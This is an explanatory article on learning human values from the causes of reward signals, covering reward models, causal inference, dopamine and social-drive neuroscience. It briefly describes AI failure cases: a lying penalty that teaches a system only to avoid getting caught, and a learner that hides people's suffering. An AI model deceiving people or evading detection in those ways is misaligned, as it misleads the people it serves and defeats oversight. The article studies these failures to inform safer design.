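# Learning human values from the causes of human reward signals

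## Reward signals, values and causes

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to build machines that learn what people care about, so that nobody has to specify it all in advance. These machines learn mostly from human reactions, such as a rating out of five, a choice between two answers, a smile or a complaint. What a person cares about is only one of the many causes of these reactions. Some researchers therefore treat value learning as a causal problem. They ask whether a learner that interacts with people can work out what causes their approval, separate the causes that reflect their values from the rest, and so act well in situations that its training did not cover.

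### Three terms and how they come apart

A *reward signal* is an event that a learner learns from. It can be visible, like a rating or a smile, or physiological, like a burst of the brain chemical dopamine. A *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each situation or action produces. A video game has an explicit one, its scoring system, and the brain has one in the sense that only some events set off its reward circuitry. *Values* are what a person cares about, as distinct from any single signal, choice or statement that expresses it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, "value" means an estimate of future reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, complains that papers often mix this sense with the moral one. Here, "values" has only its everyday meaning.

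A polite smile is a reward signal that doesn't come from liking. Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024), in *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, explain that a genuine smile usually involves the muscles around the eyes as well as those that lift the mouth, while a polite one involves the mouth alone. People produce polite smiles when manners require them, whatever they feel, so a learner that counted every smile as approval would sometimes mistake manners for liking.

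In a drug rush, the brain's reward function and the person's values differ. Addicted people often feel intense urges to take a drug that they sincerely want to give up, and they can feel the urge without the rush. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, the first button delivered salt water and the second delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users reported that both buttons were worthless and gave only salt water, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often, so anyone who inferred their values from their button presses would have been wrong.

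People who regret a purchase lacked information when they bought it. *RLHS* (2025) tested this case in an experiment. People shopped with the help of a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated their satisfaction. They then learned what they would have known in hindsight, rated again, and chose to keep or return the item. The developers had trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that took simulated hindsight into account. Once shoppers had the additional information, they scored the first at −0.16 and the second at 3.71. More information does not resolve every such case. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a snacker who keeps eating chips against his own better judgement, and a host who takes this for a preference and brings more. The paper counts the snacker's long-run wishes as his real ones, which is a reasonable choice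 but not one that a record of the chips he ate could establish.

A reward function can respond only to the information it receives. The forum post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying. An AI system loses reward only when somebody catches the lie, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught.

Researchers disagree about what values are. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats them as psychological facts that each pair an outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. On this view, people have values about things they have never thought of. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using a single number. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and rich evaluative concepts,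 and that some of a person's values may have no common scale.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A household robot brings its owner tea in the evening and stays to talk, and she smiles. The robot's engineers want to train a *reward model*, a function that predicts how much she would approve of an outcome. They collect data by repeatedly asking her which of two evenings was better. They assume that each evening has a *latent reward*, an unobserved number r, and that she usually picks the evening with the higher r.

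The standard way to make this exact is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. As Lambert derives it, each option has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Suppose an evening with tea and talk has a reward of 2 and an evening with neither has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the owner prefers the first evening. Equal rewards would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95.

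The engineers fit the rewards to the owner's choices by maximising the *likelihood* of the data, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to those choices. In practice they minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent. With the rewards above, a choice of the tea evening adds 0.31 to that sum and a choice of the other evening adds 1.31, so less probable choices affect the fit more. If the owner picks the tea evening in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

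Developers of chatbots do the same with pairs of answers to a prompt, except that a neural network computes the reward from the text. The fitted reward model then replaces the human judge while the chatbot trains. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 100 to every r changes nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that any amount that depends only on the prompt also cancels. Comparisons between two answers to one question therefore cannot show whether the judge thought both were excellent or both were dreadful. The model also treats the owner's lapses as random slips that become rarer as the gap in reward grows, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that human departures from good choice are often systematic. Even a perfect fit gives the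 engineers only a number for the whole evening and does not tell them what she liked about it.

### Why did the owner smile?

She may have smiled because she wanted the tea, because she was glad of the company, or because there were guests in the room and it was polite to smile.

A *causal graph* is a diagram of possibilities like these, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Unlike a summary of correlations, a causal model predicts what would happen if somebody intervened to change something. In the robot's graph, arrows run from tea, company and politeness to the smile, and another runs from guests to politeness.

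Suppose the robot also tends to serve tea when there are guests. Guests are then a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Setting the talk aside, suppose the house has guests on 50 of 100 evenings. The robot serves tea on 45 of those evenings and on only 5 of the others. The owner smiles on 80% of the evenings with guests and 20% of the evenings without, and tea makes no difference to her. In the robot's log, she still smiles on 37 of the 50 evenings with tea (74%) and on 13 of the 50 without (26%). A reward model given only data on tea and smiles would rate tea highly.

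An *intervention* sets one variable deliberately, so its usual causes no longer determine it. If the robot tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to make tea, guests no longer affect that decision, and the arrow from guests to tea disappears from the graph. The smile rate then settles near 50% with or without tea, so the apparent effect of tea is gone. The robot could get the same answer from its old log by comparing guest evenings only with other guest evenings, if it had recorded who was in the house.

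Ordinary chatbot data can have the same structure. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them because of their expertise. Their expertise therefore affects both the kind of answer they see and how they judge it. Users often judge replies to their own prompts, so the usual way of collecting data does not remove this link.

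Company raises a different difficulty. If the robot has never brought tea without staying to talk, then a reward of 2 for tea and nothing for talk predicts exactly the same smiles as 2 for talk and nothing for tea, or 1 for each. More evenings of the same kind will never decide the matter. A quantity is *identifiable* if the data one could collect, however much of it there is, would fix it uniquely, and here the separate rewards are not identifiable. The log lacks *overlap*, the condition that every combination of the relevant features occurs with non-zero probability. But the robot can produce the missing combinations itself. If guests are in the room each time, and the owner reacts reliably, the possible results are these:

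| What the robot does | Only tea matters | Only company matters | Only politeness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings tea and stays | smile | smile | smile |
| Brings tea and leaves | smile | no smile | smile |
| Stays without tea | no smile | smile | smile |
| Looks in and does neither | no smile | no smile | smile |

The two middle rows are enough to tell the three explanations apart. The bottom row is useful if a smile can have more than one cause, because an owner who enjoys both tea and company would smile in both middle rows, as would an owner who is merely polite. Real smiles are less reliable than this, so the robot would have to repeat each arrangement many times.

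Every such experiment relies on assumptions, because causal inference always needs some that go beyond the associations in the data, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) emphasise in *Causal Inference*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three that are sufficient for preference data: the recorded choice is the one the person would make about that pair, every confounder is recorded, and there is overlap. A person's beliefs can also be a hidden cause. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Only other information about Ben, such as that he hates anchovies, makes one explanation more likely than the other.

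### Where the idea of value learning came from

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It dates from papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, and assumes that people act more or less effectively to get what they want. De Font-Reaulx thinks that the method, as researchers usually apply it, confuses reward with value. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, the algorithm may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she actually cares about not having the flu.

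*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces the broader worry about machines with the wrong goals back to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, and credits Daniel Dewey with the first formal treatment, in 2011. Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximise reward could drift away from what people want. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, he proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability that depends on the history of the agent's interactions. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected score across the pool. For example, a robot might assign a probability of 0.5 to a utility function that values tea, 0.3 to one that values company and 0.2 to one that values neither. If it had time for only one, it would bring the tea,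 until further smiles changed the probabilities. How much a smile should change them depends on what causes smiles, which the basic proposal does not specify.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues turned the idea into an engineering plan in which one system learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and another learns how to achieve it. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

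Explicitly causal approaches are recent. In 2025, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar framed preference learning as predicting what people would choose under interventions, and called for collecting data by deliberately varying features of the answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people give a reason with each choice, because fitted reward models often rely on features that merely accompany the preferred option. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) derives how assumptions about causes limit the value functions a person can coherently have. It suggests using those limits in inverse reinforcement learning but leaves that to future work.

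### The programme as a chain of claims

The causal approach to value learning comes down to four claims:

1. Reward signals have causes that a learner can represent.
2. Some of these causes reflect the person's values.
3. Interaction can tell those causes apart from the others.
4. Values learned in this way carry over to new situations.

Each claim will get its own test, because any of them could be false even if the earlier ones are true. A robot might correctly identify what makes its owner smile, but treat every cause of smiling as something she values and fill her house with guests. It might also learn that she values tea and company without learning what she would want in a fire. De Font-Reaulx observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. A learner has to infer such values from the ones people have shown. He thinks this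 is possible because people hold many of their values for the sake of other values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more doubtful. They hold that reward functions may fail to capture even one person's values, and that learning reward functions is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

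## The human reward system and what is known of its inputs

The causes of human reward include processes in the brain. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how animals learn from reward, but they understand less about what triggers it. They know least about social rewards such as approval and sympathy, which a machine that learns from people's reactions would most need to model.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

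Most accounts of the brain's reward system start from *temporal-difference learning*, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) for each situation s, which predicts all the reward still to come from there. After every step it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The *reward prediction error* δ is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

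Suppose a light comes on, a squirt of juice worth 1 follows, and no further reward is due. A monkey's current estimate for the light is 0.5. When the juice arrives, the prediction error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with a learning rate of α = 0.2 the estimate rises to 0.6. On the next trial the error is 0.4 and the estimate rises to 0.68. After many trials the estimate is close to 1, so the juice produces almost no error, but the light now does. It comes on without warning, when the monkey expects nothing, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 its arrival gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If no juice follows the light, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the time the juice was due.

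In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the reward prediction error δ. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue announced the juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice produced none. When the expected juice did not come, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

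If dopamine works like this, a dopamine burst is a poor measure of how much a person values something. A woman who gets her tea every evening at nine may care about it a great deal and show hardly any response when it arrives. The formula also takes r as given. It describes how a monkey learns that a light means juice, but not why juice has a reward of 1 for the monkey.

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, only some dopamine neurons send signals that resemble δ, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to a different compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning. These look more like many specialised teaching signals than a single δ. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the song of an older tutor or further from it. The bird therefore rewards itself by comparing a sound with a memory,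 and the same circuits suppress these error signals when it sings to a mate. Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. Robinson and Berridge, who described the experiment with the two cocaine buttons, hold that it makes cues wanted but does not itself produce pleasure.

### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, proposes that r comes from something like a reward function in the brain, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person.) He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and he estimates in *Two subsystems* that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts with almost no knowledge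 and builds a model of the world during a lifetime. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come largely from the genome, and they determine which events count as good or bad.

The best physical evidence for this division comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes they use. In these atlases, the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus consist largely of the same few cell types repeated many times. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types, often found in only one small cluster. Neuroscientists once expected the cortex to have the greatest variety of neurons, with one estimate as high as 1,000 types.

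Chen and Macosko attribute the contrast to what each part has to do. A general-purpose learning machine can grow by adding copies of one design, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. Innate reactions have little in common, so each needs its own hardware. Even swallowing takes a circuit that drives dozens of muscles in sequence while tracking breathing, so that food does not enter the airway.

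The swallowing example also shows a limit of the evidence. We would expect a great variety of cells in the brainstem if innate circuits do many different jobs, but swallowing is not a reward, and the counts do not show how many of the other jobs involve reward. The review is also not independent support for Byrnes, because its authors thank him for the idea of the two subsystems. The atlases do make it unlikely that evolution specified a mammal's goals in a few lines, as programmers did for the chess program AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

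The learning subsystem changes with experience, while the steering subsystem's rules mostly stay the same. However, events such as puberty or a gain in body fat alter the strength of the steering subsystem's drives, so a person's reward function is slightly different at fifteen than at ten.

### Bodily rewards

Bodily needs are the best-understood inputs. Researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and the urge to breathe in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. The circuits for hunger are known in some detail. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. The hunger neurons also raise the animal's tolerance of pain, so the effects of hunger and injury do not simply add up.

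A 2009 experiment by Tindell and colleagues shows the same dependence more sharply. They taught rats that one cue came before a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, and that another came before a squirt of intensely salty water. The rats liked the sugar and disliked the salt. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain that responds to rewards, fired strongly at the sugar cue but not at the salt cue. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that depleted their bodies of salt, a state these animals had never been in, and presented the cues again without any solution. The neurons now fired strongly at the salt cue from its first appearance, before the rats had tasted salt in this state. When they later tasted it, they liked it.

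The simple form of temporal-difference learning cannot produce this result. A learner that had stored an estimate of −1 for the salt cue would still have that estimate on the first trial after the drugs, and would have to taste salt again before it could change. The rats must have stored the fact that the cue meant salt and, when it appeared, combined that fact with information about what their bodies lacked. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites the experiment as evidence that the brain recomputes both wanting and liking according to the animal's condition.

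An observer who recorded only what the rats drank would see them reject salty water one day and seek it the next, and might attribute the change to noise. Both behaviours are consistent with a causal graph in which reward depends on both the salt and the body's need for it. Value learners face the same problem with people, because they rarely have a measurement of the body's need.

### Social rewards

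Much less is known about the inputs to social rewards. Loneliness is a partial exception. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. In humans, Chen and Macosko list a few surgical patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity while doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that these regions can produce social feelings, but they don't show what normally triggers those feelings, which a value learner would need to know.

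That gap is hard to fill because of the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague whose work she admires, and feels ashamed. The genome cannot contain a detector for admired colleagues. She learned that concept, and it is stored somewhere in her cortex as one unlabelled pattern among many, yet some innate circuit has to respond to it.

Byrnes has worked on this problem for several years. He set out his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and revised it as a 2026 preprint of the same name. He starts with the example of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude innate detector for small skittering things, which makes people jump. A learning circuit elsewhere takes the person's thoughts as input and learns to predict when the jump will come. It eventually responds to the word "spider", to cobwebs and to a certain corner of the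 basement, and its prediction can itself trigger the reaction. A fixed reflex thus becomes attached to learned concepts that the genome does not have to specify.

He thinks that people recognise one another in a similar way. Innate detectors for faces, voices and gait train a circuit to signal when someone is thinking of a person, even when nobody is there. That signal briefly turns attention away from the body's own sensations, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. The steering subsystem can treat it as such and respond with reward or punishment.

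*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the resulting rewards into four streams, depending on whether your brain has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: their pleasure feels good, their pain feels bad | Approval: it feels good when they are pleased with me |
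| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their pain feels good | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

If this account is roughly right, the reward system rewards some things that are far from what people say they value. The sympathy stream makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping the friend, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or starting to regard him as an enemy. The same stream gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks most people don't want to do this because the approval stream outweighs that motive. A machine with a perfect model of a person's sympathy stream that treated it as her values would learn to hide suffering from her.

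*Social drives 2* (2025) applies the idea to approval. Wanting friends and idols to be pleased with oneself leads people to help others, but also to shift blame and flatter. It makes thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds. People can also get a small dose of approval by imagining how they look to others, because the brain can produce reward from a thought alone. Byrnes suspects many people do this thousands of times a day. He believes that this shapes even what they regard as their true selves. For example, someone whose friends admire long walks will describe her reading in bed as a bad habit.

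Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the circuits that predict them, but he calls the particular social drives speculative and at best oversimplified. Under *Social drives 2*, he says that to his knowledge nobody has yet found the two groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies.

Another objection in that discussion is that a desire for approval explains why people are honest among friends who admire honesty, but not why they punish liars, unless everybody already understands such punishment as a sign of caring about honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could have begun without any concern for approval. People get angry with those who make their lives worse, observers learn to take anger as a sign of what someone dislikes, and a person can then show her loyalties by getting angry at the right things. This is plausible, but it adds another step that nobody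 has tested. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the more common view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules, and offers a cultural explanation.

The project would give AI designers a worked example of a reward function that sometimes leads to real concern for others. Byrnes hopes to learn from it how to build an AGI that cares about people's welfare for its own sake. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers how something like human social instincts might work in a machine, though he warns that the ideas need much more scrutiny. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from systems that learn continually from reward, as he thinks brains do. According to Asterisk, his model will have little to offer AI safety if large language models reach general intelligence without such a design.

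A map of human drives could also help a machine built only to understand people. It would indicate which variables might explain a smile, such as whether the person feels watched, and by whom. Copying the drives into the machine is riskier. Chen and Macosko point out that sugar, addictive drugs and social media exploit the human reward function, because evolution shaped it for a world that did not contain them.

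### Does a person have one reward function?

All of this assumes that a human reward function exists. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines this as a person's innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. The function would assign non-zero values to food, sex, injury and illness, but not to ice cream, books or particular friends, which people have to learn to value. Under this definition, the function describes a person's most fundamental values, because all their other values develop from it.

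Butlin then gives reasons to doubt that this is a good target for AI. Psychologists widely accept that people have several systems for learning what is valuable. If those systems respond to different rewards, a person has several reward functions rather than one. If reinforcement learning is a bad model of human choice, a person may have none. It is also unclear where the learner ends and its environment begins. In standard theory, reward reaches the learner from outside, whereas animals have to generate it internally from what they perceive. On that view, the learner is only a part of the brain, and a surgeon could give it plenty of reward with an electrode.

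Having several reward functions would make the causal approach harder, but not impossible. A learner can represent more than one internal signal, and Byrnes proposes hundreds or more, including one that sums up how good a thought seems overall. But behaviour would then provide even less evidence about each signal. For example, a person who hesitates over a cake might have one system that weakly favours eating it, or two that strongly conflict.

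Whether people have a reward function depends partly on the definition of reinforcement learning. There is little reason to think that people do it in the strict sense of maximising a discounted sum of numbers. But the evidence is overwhelming that people and animals repeat what has worked out well for them, and something in the brain has to determine what counts as working out well.

The electrode raises a different problem, since it would produce reward without anything the patient cares about. Butlin takes some reassurance from the range of things people find rewarding. If social rewards require real friends, and if learning and exploring are rewarding in themselves, then a life rich in reward would contain much of what philosophers list as making a life good. But this holds only for rewards produced in the usual way, so a machine would have to protect the causes of reward as well as the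 signal.

### Does the brain compute values?

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each option a number and assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher number. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain usually chooses this way. They define value as the worth of a single item on one scale that covers everything from apples to leisure time. They accept that the brain can calculate such values when it has to, but argue that it seldom does. For example, a thirsty person offered an orange or a car doesn't need to calculate the value of either to choose between them.

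Neuroscientists have found many neurons whose activity rises with the value of an option. In an early study of this kind, however, the neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse, as one would expect if they registered a preference. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which as far as they knew nobody had tried. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml.

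They propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do, through a design called *actor-critic*. A critic predicts future reward and computes the prediction error, and an actor uses that error to make actions more or less likely. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then behaves perfectly, but those strengths don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

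In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second pair, apparently because it had been the right choice in its own pair. A reward model fitted to those choices would wrongly assign a higher value to losing than to winning.

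Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that methods of this kind do not get rid of value. Such methods adjust a policy π, the probability of taking action a in situation s, in the direction that increases total reward J. The standard formula for that direction is

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where ∇ stands for the effect of small changes to the policy's settings, E is an average over the situations and actions that the learner meets, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect in future after taking action a in situation s. The learner doesn't need Q in order to act, but it does need an estimate of Q in order to improve, because Q determines how strongly each action gets reinforced. The reward of the moment cannot take its place. Putting the kettle on brings nothing until the tea is ready, so a learner that counted only immediate reward would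 never learn to do it. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that researchers have overlooked this because they so often use tasks in which each choice pays off at once, where reward and value are the same.

This reply rules out one way of explaining behaviour without value, but it does not show that the brain represents value. Fox and Loewenstein take the criticisms seriously and direct them at the assumptions behind both kinds of method, such as that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk. Where these assumptions fail, value in the usual sense may not exist. The dispute does not rule out reward, since an actor-critic learner still needs a source of it, but it does weaken the inference from choices to numerical values. A learner that observes only people's choices may recover which option they favour in each familiar setting and still be badly wrong about how the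 options compare across settings.

### Values outside the reward system

A person's values may also show in how she divides up possibilities before she evaluates them. For example, a woman who no longer believes in the dietary laws of her childhood religion might still plan lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different meal. In reinforcement learning, reward functions and value estimates apply to a list of situations and actions that someone has already drawn up. Some philosophers think this list reflects part of what a person values, and that this part could not be recovered from her rewards alone.

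When an engineer builds a robot to escape from mazes, the goal fully explains why the robot represents walls and ignores the colour of the hedges. The woman's list may not merely reflect her rewards in this way, because people often divide up the world according to language, architecture and old habits. Gerwien and von Stutterheim found in 2018 that French speakers who watched videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Such findings show that the divisions have causes besides current reward. It is less clear whether the divisions count as values, because the woman at lunch might regard her question as a leftover and be glad to lose it. Either way, a machine that describes her options differently from the way she does may misjudge what she was choosing between.

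*Shard theory* disputes the link between adult values and innate reward on different grounds. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hold that values are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend when he is nearby. The person is inclined towards the friend rather than towards reward, even though reward produced the inclination. If so, learning a person's values would require knowing her history as well as her innate drives.

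A more radical version holds that adult values are mostly concepts learned from culture through language, and that innate drives only weakly influence them. On this view, once people have enough food and safety, strong innate rewards become too rare to settle most decisions, so people follow their society's norms. The cortex also sends signals to the regions that produce dopamine, so a learned idea such as honesty could come to generate reward itself. Sotala takes a position in between, that human values are concepts summarizing situations in which a person received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake.

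Byrnes agrees that people learn their particular desires, but he argues in *Social drives 1* that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, and that the brain otherwise soon unlearns it. He also thinks that adults from the same culture differ mainly in the strength of their innate drives, and cites research on heredity. In his account, people get a love of baggy jeans entirely from their friends, whom they have an innate wish to please.

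If a devout young man leaves his village for a city where nobody shares his faith and still quotes scripture years later, that would not show which of the two views is right. The views seem to make different predictions, since the habit should fade if desires need continuing support from innate reward and may last if learned ideas can generate their own reward. However, Byrnes also holds that people can get approval by imagining it, so the young man may keep up the habit because he still pictures the faces of people at home.

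## Reward as evidence about values

An innate reward can produce a desire for something other than the reward itself. A father may have come to love his son partly because the boy's laughter gave him pleasure, but he would refuse a pill that gave him the same pleasure while the boy was unhappy. An account of reward has to explain both how he learned something from the pleasure and why the pleasure isn't what he wants.

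In standard reinforcement learning, the learner uses a single number, the reward, to correct its estimates and also tries to maximize it. It is hard to find anything in people that could serve both functions, because a teaching signal has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, whereas people ultimately aim at things like truth, fairness and the well-being of their children. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this the puzzle of reward.

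### Nativism and the goal-based view

*Nativism* identifies reward with the signals that certain stimuli trigger innately, above all high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Other things, such as money, get their value by predicting these stimuli. Nativism fits temporal-difference learning well because the signal is stable and has a fixed list of causes. De Font-Reaulx objects that if nativism were true, science and love would be mere means to innate rewards, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that set off the signal. Researchers call getting the reward signal without its normal causes *wireheading*. People treat mild versions of it, such as compulsive phone scrolling, as a problem and can resist them on reflection.

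A nativist could answer the first objection by adding company, approval and curiosity to the list of innate rewards. That would not answer the second objection, because a button could trigger those signals too.

Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that the natural environment does not supply rewards the way a video game awards points. An animal experiences the taste of an apple as a sensation like any other and has to work out how much that taste is worth. A hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam, and it would be odd to count moral convictions and moods as part of the external environment.

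They defend a *goal-based view*, on which reward is progress towards a goal:

reward = distance to the goal before − distance to the goal after

Suppose a woman is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. If the two shortfalls combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, her distance from the goal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 3 units of water would reduce the distance to 4, for a reward of 1. Eating 4 units of food instead would reduce it to 3, for a reward of 2. Once she has enough water, more of it brings no reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn other targets of this kind, such as financial security or moral worth, and try to keep them all in balance.

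Their evidence includes a brain-imaging experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elphants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the animals were worth money, so people may still have been pursuing a single quantity. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review broader evidence that goals affect what people find rewarding. For example, marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the time they were aiming for, and people can learn immediately from a new, otherwise neutral outcome if it fits their current goal.

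There is good evidence that goals change what people find rewarding, but it does not explain why people adopt one goal over another. Nobody is born wanting to prove a theorem. De Font-Reaulx argues that acquiring such a goal looks like learning, but that learning already requires something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their argument is circular on this point and that they do not know how people arrive at goals. Molinaro and Collins also concede some circularity, though they think it might help to explain habits and addiction.

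### Reward signals as evidence of a hidden quantity

In De Font-Reaulx's own answer, *evidentialism*, the reward signal corrects a person's estimates, but the person aims at *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the signal gives evidence about. He compares this to sight. Light on the retina changes a driver's estimate of how far away a tree is, but she wants to avoid the tree, not a pattern on her retina. A manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it arises. Reasoning can also change an estimate directly. A man who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

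In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of going from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The person never observes θ. After each step she receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ as well as on what happened. She has beliefs b(θ) about the possible values of θ and revises them by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b_old(θ)

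The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each possibility gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the signal. She values a situation by averaging its value under each possibility, weighted by her beliefs. If she correctly models how the signals arise, and they do not systematically mislead her, her beliefs will concentrate on the true parameter, θ*.

A simpler learner can do without Bayes' rule. It can use o in place of the reward in temporal-difference learning and keep a separate estimate for each situation. Its estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average:

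E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

The signal can therefore be noisy, as long as the errors cancel out. De Font-Reaulx gives a case where they do not, because basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose, for illustration, that a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 0.6 and a doughnut 0.2, while the signal averages 0.6 for lentils and 0.9 for doughnuts. Someone who eats a thousand of each will become very confident that doughnuts are better.

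She could correct the error if she knew that sugar adds 0.7 to the signal. But she cannot learn this from the signal, because an average of 0.9 is equally compatible with a basic value of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.7, or with a basic value of 0.9 and no bonus. The basic value and the bonus are not identifiable, like the separate rewards for tea and company in the robot's log. She needs other information, such as how doughnuts affect her health, and the belief that health matters.

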